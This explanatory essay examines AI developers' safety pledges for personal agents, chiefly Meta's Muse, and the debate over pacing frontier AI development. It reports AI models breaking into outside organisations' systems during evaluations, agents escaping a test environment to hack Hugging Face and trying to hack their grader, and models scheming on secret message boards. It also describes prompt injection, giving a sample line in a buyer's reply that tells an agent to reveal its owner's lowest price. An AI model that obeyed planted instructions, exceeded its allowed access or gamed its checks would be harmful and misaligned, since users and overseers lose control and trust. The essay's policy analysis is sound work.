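# Safety pledges by AI developers for personal agents, and how they are verified

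## Personal agents and the three pledges made about them

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, data and devices. It can answer email, book a flight, negotiate a phone bill or buy groceries, but it needs access that most people give to nobody outside their family. Some developers have responded to concerns about this access with public statements about how carefully they work. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made three such statements on 15 September 2026. He said that Meta had held back its agent, Muse, for safety work, that it uses independent evaluators, and that it has committed most of its computing capacity to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.

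Only the statement about computing capacity is clearly a pledge in the strict sense, though all three can loosely be called pledges. Strictly, a pledge is a public promise that a developer makes outside any law and outside its safety framework. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached.

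### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot returns text, which may be wrong but has no effect until the reader acts on it. A personal agent can act as its owner because it holds the owner's credentials (passwords, logins and card details). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse keeps these in secure storage, and the model uses them without seeing them. This guards against leaked passwords but does less to protect against bad decisions the agent makes after logging in.

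Agents also work unattended, so a mistake can continue for hours before anyone looks. In his open letter of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg described an agent that will work "24/7 on your behalf". Muse keeps working after its user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval.

A personal agent also reads text written by strangers. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, to make it act against its user. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent, as are many peer models. Meta wrote the report for the model's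 release inside its Meta AI assistant, so it doesn't show how much of this weakness remains in the agent now on sale.

Finally, an agent's actions affect people who never agreed to deal with one. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

The programmer Simon Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains that the agent follows instructions planted in the untrusted content with the user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack. Engineers at Meta generalised the idea into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*. It says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems,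 and changing things in the outside world. Meta presented the rule as a measure for the current state of robustness research. Sophos concedes that the jobs people want agents to do tend to require all three.

OpenClaw is an agent popular with software developers, but agents of its type had not caught on widely when Meta launched Muse, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Muse is Meta's attempt at a mass-market agent of this type. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Each customer's agent runs on its own virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud. OpenAI's Dots and the agent from Instinct,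 another developer, are products of the same kind.

### One task, from request to payment

Meta lists "selling a car for more" among the things Muse can do. Suppose an owner asks Muse to sell her car and tells it she will take no less than $9,000.

To list the car, the agent searches her email for service records and the original invoice, looks up prices for similar cars, logs in to a marketplace and posts an advertisement. The likely errors are ordinary. The agent might leave out a repaired dent, and the buyer who finds it will blame her. It might also copy her home address from the invoice into the public advertisement.

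Once replies come in, the agent is reading text from strangers who want something. One reply might contain a line telling any AI assistant to state the seller's lowest price, or to forward the last message from her insurer. The sender needs no password, because the agent already has access to her mailbox. All three properties in Meta's rule are present, and it is hard to see which one the designers could remove, because the agent has to read the replies, see the records and answer the buyers to sell the car.

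A great deal therefore depends on approval. Muse checks with its owner before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel allows an outgoing action, blocks it or refers it to her. But haggling with a dozen buyers could easily take a hundred messages. Meta executives told Axios they were aware that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the owner has authorised them. If on Monday she gives Muse standing permission to answer buyers, a message revealing her lowest price may go out under it on Wednesday. This would break no rule, because the permission was wider than she realised.

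When Muse spends money, for example on the listing fee, it can use a card number that works only once, so a dishonest merchant never learns the real one. The one-time number doesn't help if the agent pays the wrong party. In a car sale, the large payment goes to the owner, which creates a different risk. Forged "payment received" emails are an old fraud, but now the agent may read one and tell the owner to hand over the keys.

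Another question is whose interest the agent serves. Zuckerberg has talked about taking a "very small cut" of transactions, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. It is unclear whether that would apply to a private car sale. If it did, Meta would earn nothing until the deal closed, even if the owner could get a better offer by waiting. If the agent accepted a poor deal, the owner would struggle to tell whether it had negotiated badly or hurried to close.

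The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides responsibility for securing an agent among the developer of the underlying model, the deployer who runs the agent, and users. The developer is responsible for defending the model against prompt injection, and the deployer for controls built into the infrastructure. With Muse, Meta is both developer and deployer, so a safety statement by Meta could in principle cover everything in the sale except the owner's own choices.

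### The summer of 2026

Shortly before Zuckerberg's post, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and Meta had each broken into the systems of outside organisations that had no part in the cybersecurity evaluations the models were undergoing. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter called these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models, the most capable of their time, autonomously launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies. In Meta's case, the evaluation partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and left internet access open, and Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability to get into another organisation's systems. Zuckerberg's post came out days later, in August, and Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted the timing in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

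The models in these incidents were working on hacking tasks, not acting as personal agents, and the incidents can't be used to estimate how often Muse would misbehave when handling a car listing. Their narrower relevance is that, during a test, a model from the family that powers Muse acted against strangers because someone else had got a setting wrong.

Pressure to slow down had been building before Meta's incident became public. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had backed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He also wanted third-party evaluators to have extensive access to frontier systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said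 his company would do something similar (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Zuckerberg responded the following Tuesday without mentioning Amodei by name.

### What Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September

In a short post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely, then gave examples from his own company.

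He wrote that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security" and added that Meta had not called for everyone else to do the same first. He called the use of independent evaluators and advisors industry best practice and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, "already does this today in several areas". He also wrote that one of the best ways to develop the technology safely is to devote "the significant majority of compute" (computing capacity) to serving people rather than to a race for recursive self-improvement. He added, "Meta has made this commitment and other labs can do this as well."

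The post described the majority as "significant", though some accounts say "vast". "Significant" appears in a copy of the full text that a user of the forum Free Republic posted the same evening, and in the direct quotations in Barmann's *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Zuckerberg had used the same phrase in his August letter. "Vast" may have come from translation, since the Argentine news site Infobae rendered the phrase as "la gran mayoría", which translates naturally back into English as "the vast majority".

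Neither "significant majority" nor "vast majority" specifies a number, but a significant majority could be 60 or 65 per cent, while most readers would take a vast majority to mean about 90 per cent. The weaker wording could therefore leave a share three or four times as large for self-improvement.

### What kind of statement each claim is

How much anyone can rely on these claims depends on what kind of statement each one is. A report of past conduct is already true or false, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything. A promise about the future is binding, at least morally, but nobody can yet know whether the developer will keep it. A clause in a safety framework is a promise that includes a procedure. It typically sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The developer may also have to judge the residual risk, which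 is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The developer wrote the clause and can rewrite it. A legal duty is different because someone other than the developer can enforce it.

The claim about Muse describes a past safety delay, meaning a release or training run that a developer holds back for a stated safety or security reason. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the release of Muse, the product, whose model is Muse Spark. He did not claim that Meta had stopped training anything. He gave no dates and did not say what Meta had to fix before the release. He also did not promise to delay future releases, so Meta could release its next agent without delay and not contradict the post. The closest thing to a commitment is the opening line about moving at a safe pace, but that is a view about what every laboratory should do, and it leaves each one to judge its own pace.

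Zuckerberg wrote that Meta already uses independent evaluators in "several areas". Independent evaluation means testing or review by people the developer does not employ, who can reach and state their own conclusions. Some evidence supports his claim. Meta has published results from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, and Irregular was running the test that went wrong in the summer. Zuckerberg did not specify which areas he meant, or whether Meta would let the evaluators publish a bad result. The practice he described also falls short of Amodei's request for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access inside a laboratory. Outside evaluators usually get only a finished model to test. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly posted that laboratories should have external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launches. His recommendation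 is somewhat stronger than Zuckerberg's statement, but it doesn't commit Meta to a particular evaluator or a date.

The compute claim is a promise, though Zuckerberg oddly referred to it as one Meta had already made. It likely originated in his August letter, which he mentioned at the top of the post. In the letter, he argued that "the significant majority of intelligence must be directed by people", and that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies must together build enough capacity for this. He also wanted enough left over for recursive self-improvement, the activity that worried him, "to remain competitive". The August version was mostly a condition on the whole industry's computing capacity. The newsletter Sources read it as more a plan to outbuild others in the race than to stop it. By September it had become a commitment by Meta alone, and the wording no longer mentioned staying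 competitive.

It is hard to say what would break the promise. Self-improvement compute is the capacity a developer spends on AI systems developing better AI systems, rather than on serving users. Zuckerberg contrasted "serving people" with "racing towards recursive self-improvement", but much of an AI company's work doesn't fit clearly into either category. Meta could count the whole training run for the next Muse Spark as serving people if engineers direct it and the model later goes into a free product, while a critic could count it as self-improvement if AI agents wrote most of the training code. The post gives no percentage, no starting date and no rule for such cases.

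Zuckerberg did not tie any of the three claims to a clause in Meta's framework or to a statute. He mentions the law once in the post, as an incentive, writing that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm". Such liability applies after the harm is done, and would not by itself require Meta to delay a release, give an evaluator access or cap the compute it uses for self-improvement.

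The August letter comes closer to a framework clause. In it, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent board of directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This specifies who decides and when, which the September post does not. A board with that power could make delays like the one for Muse mandatory whenever a model fails the criteria, provided the criteria are strict enough for a model to fail.

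## The case for letting each developer set its own pace

Zuckerberg's September post has only a few lines of argument for letting each laboratory set its own pace. Most of the reasoning is in the August letter, where he set out a theory of what makes AI safe. Much of the published criticism is about Meta and doesn't address the theory, so it helps to state the theory in its strongest form first.

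### From conflicting values to a balance of power

Zuckerberg argues in the letter that no single superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone. People want incompatible things, so the system would have to rank some people's values above others'. He says the conventional view is that developers could build one benevolent superintelligence if they had enough time to perfect the technology, but he thinks extra research time wouldn't help because it wouldn't resolve these disagreements.

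Zuckerberg therefore looks for safety in the way democracies and markets restrain power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair their own weak points. On this theory, the danger comes from unequal access, and the worst thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

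The theory also redefines alignment, which researchers often use to mean getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers intend. Zuckerberg uses it to mean that an agent shares the goals of the person it works for, rather than the company's, within legal and safety boundaries. His example of failure is a model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it treated standardised testing as unethical.

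Under this definition, safety helps developers sell their agents. Few people will give access to their email and bank card to an agent that works against them, and a developer whose agents ignore their users will lose those users to a competitor. In the September post, Zuckerberg predicted that trust and alignment would soon distinguish one agent from another, and that any laboratory neglecting alignment would fall behind. If he is right, an outside body that set the pace would mostly delay work that developers already have reason to do.

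This is a good argument for everyday failures. If an agent keeps booking the wrong flight, its users will notice within days, and the developer will hear about it sooner than any regulator could. According to The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of reactions to the letter, Adam Thierer took a similar position in National Review, asking why society should not allow experimentation and deal with problems as they arise. That approach works when failures are small, visible and reversible. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological weapons. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk and governments to control the physical materials, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. But in an epidemic one person's agent does not cancel out another's, and even the first harmful example could be very bad.

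The argument from conflicting values is also incomplete, because it explains why no system could please everyone but not why models from three companies broke into strangers' computers during tests this summer. Those break-ins had nothing to do with a dispute over values. Keeping a system within the limits its developer has set is a separate problem, and more research time might well help with it. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question of who holds power, when recent revelations about OpenAI models scheming on secret message boards had made control a practical concern. Zuckerberg does discuss loss of control in the letter, but his remedy is again to have many agents check each other, which works only if they don't all fail in the same way.

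### Liability and the engineering view

Users' distrust gives a developer little reason to protect people who are not its customers. Liability is supposed to provide that reason. Suppose that releasing an agent now, instead of in three months, adds a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $200 million. If waiting would lose the company $150 million in sales, and it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait without being ordered to. But if the victims could prove and recover only a quarter of their losses, the expected bill would fall to $50 million and the company would release the agent now.

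Meta's history offers evidence for both sides. The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* notes that, weeks before the September post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits in which U.S. states alleged that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. A settlement that large would get any board's attention, but it came long after the products did. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* values the company at $1.8 trillion, so the settlement is about 1 per cent of its value. Liability does not work for the gravest harms, because no company could pay for them.

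Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, reaches the same conclusion as Zuckerberg, but because he regards AI safety as an engineering matter. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises his argument at a Salesforce conference that humans build AI systems and can therefore control them, which reduces the need for new regulation or a slowdown. Zuckerberg said he agreed. But according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, Huang also said that a company should not release a product it has doubts about, and that if development starts to feel uncontrollable, it should pause, fix the problem and then continue.

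Huang told CBS that companies should answer to existing law before legislators write new rules for AI (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory could lose control of a system without the world ending. Still, someone who puts the risk at zero has little reason to leave a margin for error. Huang's company, Nvidia, also has a lot to lose from a slowdown, because it sells the chips on which much of the industry runs.

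Zuckerberg returned to the engineering theme in October. Asked to estimate the probability that AI leads to mass destruction, he declined. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that The Irish Times carried, that he saw AI as something that can be "engineered with normal guardrails". He contrasted this with an "anthropomorphic vision" in which AI acts on its own.

Even if Huang is right about the technology, treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem doesn't obviously favour self-regulation. Aircraft makers design their own safety features, but outside authorities certify the aircraft. His advice about release also doesn't cover the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. A company could follow his rule and never release a product it had doubts about, yet still have a model break into somebody's servers during an evaluation.

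### Whether adoption by billions would show that alignment is solved

Zuckerberg's boldest claim in the letter is that if billions of people one day use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because people could not adopt agents on that scale otherwise. He adds that this should be enough to create the balance of power on which safety depends.

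The logic is valid, but the premise is doubtful. Mass adoption requires only that people believe their agents serve them, and they can be wrong about that. Billions of people adopted Facebook and Instagram, which did not settle whether the products were good for them. Muse is already a small example. The Irish Times reported in October that it was still the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores in the United States, while a small number of users accused it of accessing or sharing private information without permission. Those complaints are too few to establish a widespread fault, though the download figures don't rule one out.

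A product can be popular and satisfy nearly all its users while failing on an enormous scale. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent leaks something private in one task out of every 10,000, and its owner gives it five tasks a day. Over a year, she has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one leak. If owners notice only a tenth of leaks, fewer than 2 per cent of them will notice one in a year. With a billion users, there would be about 180 million leaks a year.

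Scrutiny by users is weaker than it sounds, because each person sees only her own results and often can't tell a bad result from bad luck. *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), by Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until 2025, raises the case of a free assistant that advertisers can pay to steer its owner towards their products. An owner steered to a slightly worse hotel would probably never find out. The privacy that Meta promises could make such faults harder to find. Zuckerberg wants a mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. That would protect users from Meta, but it could also deprive the company of the records it would need to spot a pattern of failures.

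Adoption is even less useful for judging how agents affect people who don't use them. Austin asks what happens when an agent's owner values bullying or misinformation, or wants a strategy for oppressing a whole community. In those cases, an agent that serves its owner faithfully is more dangerous to others than one that serves her badly. Some of the harm might be legal. According to Futurism, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said of Zuckerberg's earlier plans for personal superintelligence that business owners who got it would choose to automate other people's work if they could. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment includes legal and safety boundaries, which could stop the worst uses. But a developer has to decide where those boundaries lie, so the theory still depends on a company's values, which it was meant to remove.

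A further difficulty is that many agents may share one model. Suppose a fraudster sends the same message to a million agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of falling for it. If the agents fail independently, each such fraud takes money from about 10,000 owners. If they all run on one model, a message that fools one agent will probably fool most of the others. In the extreme case, one fraud in 100 catches every agent and the rest catch none. The average loss is the same in both cases, but buyers and developers can learn from small, regular losses, whereas they would get no warning of a fraud that catches every agent at once. Real agents would fall between these extremes, because their owners' instructions and data differ.

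A million agents on one model therefore balance each other's power less than a million people do, and they might not compete at all. In July a large group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Those agents were in a test and had no rival owners to serve, so the incident can't show how personal agents would treat one another. But it is a reason not to assume that agents from one developer will restrain each other.

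### Rivals, switching and who would hold the brake

Meta can answer much of this by pointing to its competitors. The balance that Zuckerberg describes includes several leading laboratories whose models have different values, so a fault in Muse need not exist in an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic. Competition also gives some protection to people who deal with a Muse user. If one person's Muse is selling a car with a repaired dent, the buyer may have another company's agent that asks about repairs. But this protects only people who have an agent. Austin points out that 22 per cent of Americans have no broadband at home and that a third of the world's population has no internet access.

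Having several developers helps less if their models share the same faults. In the letter, Zuckerberg defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as important to open models. Distillation spreads abilities cheaply, but it might also spread weaknesses from one developer's models to another's.

Users who lose trust in an agent can switch, though this is harder than changing chatbots. After a year, an agent has its owner's logins, standing permissions and a detailed memory of her habits. Meta says that Muse Wonder, the model it released in October, is better at remembering information across conversations. Better memory makes an agent more useful but also harder to leave. Other companies can act as a check too. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its website soon after the launch, which restrained Meta, but users had no say in the decision.

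In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, agrees with Zuckerberg that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous. But he warns that personal agents can create an "illusion of decentralization", because users tell their agents what to do while the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost.

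Meta's strongest argument is against the alternative, a coordinated slowdown. Someone would have to decide how fast laboratories could go and whether each had complied. The leading companies would be well placed to write those rules, and a common pace could preserve their lead. Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that he worried much more about a small number of laboratories controlling something so capable than about wide access to it, The Next Web reported. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations, according to The Standard. Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that rivals could coordinate.

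This objection applies even if every criticism of Muse is correct. But it is a better argument against a pact run by the leading laboratories than against a public authority that answers to courts and voters. Letting each laboratory choose its own pace also concentrates power, since the decision may rest with one chief executive. Zuckerberg concedes in the letter that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence.

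### Meta's record as evidence

Many critics of the letter doubted that its author meant it. The Week quotes Dave Lee of Bloomberg, who argued that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* similarly suggested that a cynic would see a company making a virtue of falling behind. Events since then give Lee's suspicion some support. On the day of the letter, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was releasing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, the numbers needed to run it, and would do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta has kept its best model, Muse Wonder, with which it claims to have caught up with its rivals, closed, so people can use it only through Meta.

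Zuckerberg's record matters because he is asking the public to rely on each developer's judgement, although a bad motive wouldn't make his argument wrong. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, writes that Altman and Amodei have worried in public about runaway AI since the 2010s, whatever their commercial interests, while Zuckerberg spent those years building social networks with little apparent thought for the consequences. Austin adds that Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars against political candidates who favour AI regulation. This spending is especially relevant to the liability argument, because Meta is trying to influence who writes the laws that it says give it reason enough to be careful.

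### A month's delay and several months' delay

Zuckerberg's statements about delay are hard to reconcile. In the letter, he warned that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's leadership, and he put a high value on a two-month lead. On the Sources podcast, he called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. Then in September, he cited Muse's delay of several months as an example of responsible conduct. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported both that delay and his warning about a one-month slowdown without noting any tension between them.

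One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a delay that a company chooses from one that a government imposes. A company can delay a product until it has fixed a particular fault, whereas a government review might hold up every product for a fixed period, including those with nothing wrong. The letter is mainly about policy, and instead of a fixed review, Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government copies of new models partway through training, so that the government can strengthen critical systems before the models are released.

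But he fears that foreign laboratories will use the lost time to catch up, and they can do that whoever ordered the delay. The number of American laboratories that stop at once matters more. When Meta delays alone, the others carry on and the country keeps its lead. This reconciles the statements, but it makes Muse a weak example for other developers. TechTarget cited a New York Times assessment that Muse Spark did not perform as well as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position could pause without reducing the national lead, so its example is little help in deciding what the leading developer should do.

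The distinction between a product and a model is a better defence. Meta had released Muse Spark in April, months before the agent built on it went on sale, so the delay held back a product while the model was already in use. Zuckerberg's complaint on the podcast was about advanced models that the public can't use at all. The two positions are therefore consistent, although some press reports confused the two by calling Muse a model. However, under this defence the Muse delay is no longer an answer to Amodei, because he wanted developers to slow the growth of models' capabilities, and delaying an app doesn't do that.

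In October, Zuckerberg also made the wider claim that Meta had at times slowed its internal AI work to make sure its products were safe. That would be closer to what Amodei asked for, but the published interview includes no dates or details.

Zuckerberg's letter is less absolute than its most quoted line. He allows that when American laboratories lead by more than a few months, taking more time to reduce new risks may produce safer results. The time available for safety work then depends on the size of the lead, even though a serious flaw could take six months to fix when the lead is only two months. Meta has not yet had to decide in public, as a leader, whether to take that time. In October Zuckerberg said that Muse Wonder had brought the company to the frontier and that development would probably go quite a bit faster from there. If he is right, Meta's next safety delay could harm the country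 in the way he warned about in August.

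## The case for coordinated pacing and outside authority

Zuckerberg's opponents share his fear that a developer who delays will hand the lead to somebody else. They argue that if a careful developer loses ground by waiting, nobody should expect developers to wait on their own, so either the companies must slow down together or a government must make them. The best-known supporters of this view run AI companies themselves and do not want development to stop. They want what they call "pacing", which means slower progress, with outsiders checking that the extra time goes into safety.

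### From a staff letter to a three-step plan

The term "pacing" comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Amodei and people at Meta. The signatories urged the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but did not ask anyone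 to slow down yet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that companies and governments should lay the groundwork for coordination early, because without it they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or do it by much worse means. OpenAI endorsed the open letter as a company. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported. On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules.

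Three days later, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for it. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

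Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This answers Zuckerberg's doubt that more research time would help, at least for systems that ignore their instructions.

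In the first of his three steps, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. He takes this idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

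Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg had called that practice "quite dangerous". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, as Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

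Only one step drew firm commitments, and it doesn't slow AI development by itself. Amodei values it because it would let outsiders verify later promises about pace.

### Two developers with the same choice

A small example shows why verification comes first. Two developers each have a personal agent nearly ready, and each can delay it for more safety work or ship it early. The numbers represent how well each company does.

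| | Second developer delays | Second developer ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer delays** | 3 each | First gets 1, second gets 4 |
| **First developer ships early** | First gets 4, second gets 1 | 2 each |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by shipping, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if its rival delays, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival ships. So both ship and get 2, though each would get 3 if both delayed.

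Now suppose that any developer that ships an unsafe product loses L through lost users, lawsuits or fines. If its rival waits, it gets 4 − L by shipping early and 3 by waiting. If its rival ships, it gets 2 − L by shipping and 1 by waiting. In both cases, waiting is better exactly when L is greater than 1. If L is 1.5, each developer waits without any pact. If L is 0.5, both ship and get 1.5 each, half of what they would get if both waited.

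The dispute with Meta is partly about how large L is. When Zuckerberg says that laboratories already have the incentive to move at a safe pace, he is in effect claiming that L is above 1. Amodei's plan makes sense only if L is sometimes below 1. Both could be right about different harms, because L includes only the developer's own losses, and the developer loses nothing from a leak that the agent's owner never discovers.

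The two sides also disagree about the other numbers. If a joint delay lets a foreign laboratory catch up, 3 is too high a payoff for it. If the delay were worth only 1.5 to each developer, there would be no dilemma, because both would do better if both shipped than if both delayed. The numbers also don't measure the effect on the public. Two companies might each get 3 because the delay made their agents safer, or because customers had nobody else to buy from.

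Repetition makes cooperation easier. Developers release models every few months, so each can promise to delay for as long as the other does. If L is zero and both developers ship early in every round after a broken promise, the developer that breaks it gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as breaking it if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 50%.

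A voluntary pact works only if each side can see whether the other has cheated, which embedded evaluators are meant to make possible. For example, an essay in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Each side must also expect later rounds in which it would lose something by having cheated. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to give somebody a permanent lead may decide that this round is the last, so the pact weakens as the next advance looks more decisive. A legal penalty can deter cheating even without future rounds, provided that it is large enough and the authority can still collect it.

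### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's stated reason resembled the problem in the table. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In November, Amodei (2026) made the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company's good practices spread to its rivals more easily when it is in the lead, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field.

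The reasoning may well be correct, but it is bad news for anyone relying on pledges. A company that had built its reputation on safety withdrew a promise because it judged that keeping it would do little good if other companies did not do the same. The condition that replaced it may seldom be met. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned and hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, cites Amodei's statement that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Zuckerberg sets a similar condition in his August letter, where he accepts that taking more time may be safer when American laboratories are well ahead, so the two companies are closer on this point than their public argument suggests.

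Anthropic did later delay alone, though. In the autumn it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though no such promise required it to. The policy change therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic will never wait, but it gives outsiders less basis for holding the company to account if it decides not to.

### What became of the proposals by December

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, recommended giving evaluators similar access across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks the access so far falls short of what was promised.

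On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei's centred on legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier AI development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. A regulator could block a model that proved too dangerous.

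The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to build a successor. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which exempts safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow.

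If six more generations of models stand between today's systems and the critical level of capability, a wait of fourteen days per generation adds up to 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The proposed legal wait adds up to between 360 and 540 days, which is about the lower end of what he wanted. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, since older models can keep working on research while the new one waits.

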